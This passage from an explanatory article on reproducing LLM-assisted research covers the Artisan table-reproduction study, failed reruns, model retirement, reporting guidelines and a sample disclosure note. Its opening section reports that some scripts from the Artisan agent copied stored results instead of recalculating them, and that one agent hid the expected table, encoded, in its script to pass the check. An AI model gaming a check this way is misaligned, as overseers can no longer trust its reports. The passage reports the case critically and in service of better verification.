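Baek and Pradel (2026), in *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*, tested this kind of check with an agent called Artisan. It receives a paper, the paper's published code and data, and one results table with the numbers hidden. It has to write a script that regenerates the table and that anyone can run without the agent. Artisan succeeded on 44 of 60 tasks from 23 software-engineering papers, and the work exposed 20 errors in the papers or their files. Baek and Pradel had already confirmed by hand that all 60 tables were reproducible, so the success rate measures the agent's skill, not the share of papers whose results can be reproduced.

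A script could produce the expected number without fully recalculating it. Some of the agent's scripts only copied a results file that the original researchers had included, and others recalculated only the last step from saved intermediate results. During development, one agent hid the expected table inside its script in encoded form. Baek and Pradel therefore added a second check, in which a language model examines how each script gets its numbers.

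The analyst's files can have the same weakness. A folder that contains the twelve totals and the plotting code will reproduce the chart, but readers can't use it to check whether the totals follow from the sales records. The folder also needs the records and the program that adds them up. If a model labelled customer reviews as part of the analysis, readers can trace the results back only as far as its stored replies unless they rerun it.

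### Rerunning published studies

Attempts to reproduce published results have gone poorly so far. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) started with 85 papers from two leading software-engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete. Only five of the 18 could be run. Two of those five were partly reproduced, and none fully.

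The researchers repeated each of the five experiments up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study. They counted a published figure as reproducible if it fell within their estimated range for the middle 95% of reruns. The table shows examples from four of the studies.

| Task | Published figure | Middle 95% of reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Translating Python programs, success rate | 79.9% | 45.6% to 55.3% |
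| Translating Go programs, success rate | 85.5% | 50.1% to 54.5% |
| Summarising Python code, score | 16.38 | 14.51 to 15.49 |
| Finding vulnerable code, precision | 75.2% | 53.1% to 81.5% |
| Reading one set of system logs, score | 0.953 | 0.952 to 0.953 |

Chance alone can't explain the translation results, because the reruns agreed closely with one another and were all far below the published figures. The original paper named GPT-4 but not the snapshot, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. The gap could come from that choice or from another difference in the set-up, and nobody can now tell which.

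The vulnerability study counts as partly reproducible, but the test was easy to pass. Its precision, the share of flagged code that was vulnerable, varied so much between reruns that almost any plausible figure would have fallen inside the range. The log-reading result is much stronger evidence because its range is narrow.

Most of the 69 studies failed for ordinary reasons, such as missing scripts, unspecified library versions and bugs. The only cause specific to commercial models was model retirement, which affected five of the 18 studies whose files looked usable. Angermeir and colleagues covered one provider and two conferences and did not ask the original researchers for help, so the success rate may differ in other settings.

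Model retirement will prevent many more reruns. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues looked up the retirement dates of models named in 5,242 biomedical papers for *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026). In 42% of cases, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. The researchers read only abstracts and left out papers that said just "ChatGPT" or "Claude", for which an exact rerun may never have been possible. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a research team audited its own earlier work and found that ten of the fifteen models it had named were no longer available by July 2026.

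### What the 2025 guidelines ask for

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025, last revised June 2026) sets out what such studies must report and what they should report. The table lists the items that matter most for repeatability.

| Item | Status | What it secures |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Must | A rerun on the same model until the provider retires it |
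| Settings the researchers chose | Must | A rerun with the same sampling, if the provider still accepts the settings |
| Date of the runs | Must | A way to connect the results with later changes behind the same model name |
| All prompts | Must, except confidential material | The same input for this model or another one |
| Full log of requests and replies | Should | Recalculation from the replies, even after the model has gone |
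| Repeated runs and their spread | Should | A range against which to judge a rerun |
| An open model as a baseline | Should | A rerun of part of the study that no provider can withdraw |

Sometimes only the date of the requests shows which model was used. Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash in October 2026, so results reported only as Gemini 3.5 Flash could have come from either model.

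The version and settings lose most of their value once the provider retires the model. The log and the open baseline remain useful, yet the guidelines generally only recommend them. This leniency is reasonable because logs can contain personal data and a large open model needs expensive hardware. But for work on a hosted model, the log is the item to save first. The guidelines require it when researchers observe people using commercial tools, unless it would reveal personal or confidential information.

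If a paper reports a score of 80 for a commercial model and 60 for an open baseline, a later reader can rerun only the open model. Doing so requires exactly the same model file, so the guidelines suggest giving its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents.

Nobody has yet shown that following the guidelines makes studies easier to reproduce. Angermeir and colleagues looked for features that the more successful studies shared and found none, though five studies are too few to reveal much. Reviewers had approved some papers for a badge from the Association for Computing Machinery certifying that others could reuse their files, but a year later half of those files were incomplete, broken or too poorly documented to use. Asking a colleague to run the analyst's folder on another computer is worthwhile before the report goes out.

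### When someone else does the analysis

In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse the data behind 180 published studies, five times each. It produced no usable estimate in 11 studies. In the rest, it reached the published conclusion 80% of the time, but its average estimate was within 0.05 of the published one in only 24%. The estimates were on a standard scale that divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread within them. GPT-5.5 and the open model GLM-5.1 gave similar results, with 81% and 83% agreement on the conclusion and 34% and 31% on the estimate.

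For 82 of the studies, the researchers could compare the model with people who had reanalysed the same data. The model matched the published conclusion in 95% of these studies and the people in 83%, but the model had read the paper. Even in a version of the test that gave it only the abstract, it would usually have seen the conclusion. Across the studies, its estimates correlated moderately with the published ones (0.46) and hardly at all with the human reanalysts' (0.11). Holtdirk and colleagues accept that the model may have matched the published conclusions more often because it followed the paper more closely. A colleague who checks the analyst's March figure should therefore get the records and the definition of revenue, but not the total.

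### Remove the variation or publish it

Builders of deterministic engines treat variation as a defect for a good practical reason. If the same input always gives the same output, then any change in the output has a cause that someone can find. Without that consistency, errors can become impossible to explain. The self-audit in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* could not establish why some models had failed in the original study, because the evidence didn't show whether the cause was a fault in the model, a slow connection, or a bug in the test software.

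*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues instead that deterministic decoding follows one "fragile path" and treats it as if it were the whole model, so a single fixed reply hides both what the model can do and how it fails. Based on 480 attempts at one analysis, Cui and Alexander recommend running a task many times, with models from at least two providers, and looking at the whole distribution of results. Bertran and colleagues want AI-generated analyses to include every prompt and the results of other defensible analytical choices.

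The best evidence for this side comes from human analysts. In the original red-card study, published by Silberzahn and colleagues in 2018, 29 research teams analysed the same football data. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, so two teams picked at random would disagree 44% of the time (2 × 20/29 × 9/28). This may overstate the conflict, since two similar estimates can fall on either side of the significance threshold. But if only one team had done the work and published its code, every reader who ran the code would have got the same answer, with no sign that another team might have reached a different one.

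Running one model many times is a poor substitute for 29 teams, because the runs share the model's tendencies. In the trading-records study, Gao and Xiao found that all 150 Claude agents estimated the yearly trend by fitting a straight line. In an earlier study with human teams, 58% used a method based on relative changes, which no agent tried. The wording of the instructions may explain part of this. Nearly all 35 OpenAI agents measured trading volume in shares, so the middle half of their estimates spanned only 1.7 percentage points a year, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. Someone who had run only the OpenAI agents would have seen almost no sign that volume in dollars was rising.

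Using a second provider helps, as it would have here, but different models can miss the same things. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models mostly named the same limitations of cancer research papers, while human experts named different, complementary ones.

The spread can also be too wide because it includes mistakes. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, compared a leading model with human experts on a data-analysis task that required writing code. The experts did better on average and varied less. Bertran and colleagues discarded a third of their runs as invalid. Even among the rest, the share that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, when the prompt encouraged the agent to hunt for support than when it was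 the most sceptical one. Readers therefore need the prompts to interpret a published distribution.

The most common result is not necessarily right either, as the March total of 920 showed, and agreement between agents is even weaker evidence when they can see one another's work. When Gao and Xiao showed each agent the five top-rated reports, the estimates moved much closer together, largely because the agents imitated those reports. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

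A distribution also doesn't help someone who needs one chart to stay the same. The finance team can't enter four March totals in the accounts. If each monthly report used a fresh run, March could appear as 1,000 in one report and 870 in the next, and a manager might mistake a change of definition for a 13% fall in sales.

Gao and Xiao's proposal avoids much of the conflict by listing the choices directly instead of relying on repeated runs to reveal them. One agent lists the possible choices in an analysis, a second rates each option as valid or not before anyone has seen an estimate, and a fixed script runs combinations of the valid ones. They applied this to ten published papers at a median cost of $56 each. The system recovered the original estimates in all ten, so the stored files gave the stated results. But in eight papers, fewer than half of the valid analyses kept both the direction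 and the statistical significance of the main finding, and in two of those eight, none did. The ratings came from AI agents, and the list omits any choice that no agent thought of. Gao and Xiao caution that a sensitive result doesn't mean the original research was poor.

The analyst can do this on a small scale with one saved program that has two switches, one for refunds and one for the time zone. The program gives the same four March totals every time. The chart uses the company's definition, and a note lists the other three totals.

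### A disclosure note for the revenue chart

The example below uses invented run counts and dates. It reports the evidence from the stored files, the reruns and the second model separately, so that readers don't confuse them.

> **Monthly revenue, July 2025 to June 2026**
>
> Revenue is orders minus refunds. Months follow Sydney time, and each refund counts in the month of the original order. The March total is 870. It would be 950 if we ignored refunds, 920 if months followed UTC, and 1,000 with both changes. Claude Opus 4.7 (claude-opus-4-7, through Anthropic's API) wrote the program for this chart on 6 July 2026, with effort set to high and default sampling, since the API rejects other sampling values. The program calculates every figure without calling a model. An accountant read it and checked the March total by hand, but no second analyst has worked from the records independently. The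 report folder holds the program, the sales records as of 3 July 2026 (so later refunds are not included), the library versions, the full request and all 40 replies with their dates. Running the program in that environment gives the twelve totals and the chart shown here. We sent the same request to Claude 30 times over three days. Of the 30 programs, 29 gave the same twelve totals and one counted refunds in the month we paid them, which is compatible with a deviation rate of up to about 15%. Once Anthropic retires the model, nobody will be able to repeat this test. We also sent the request ten times to Qwen3-32B, an open model that we ran ourselves, and the folder includes the model file's checksum. Eight runs gave the same twelve totals, and two ignored refunds.
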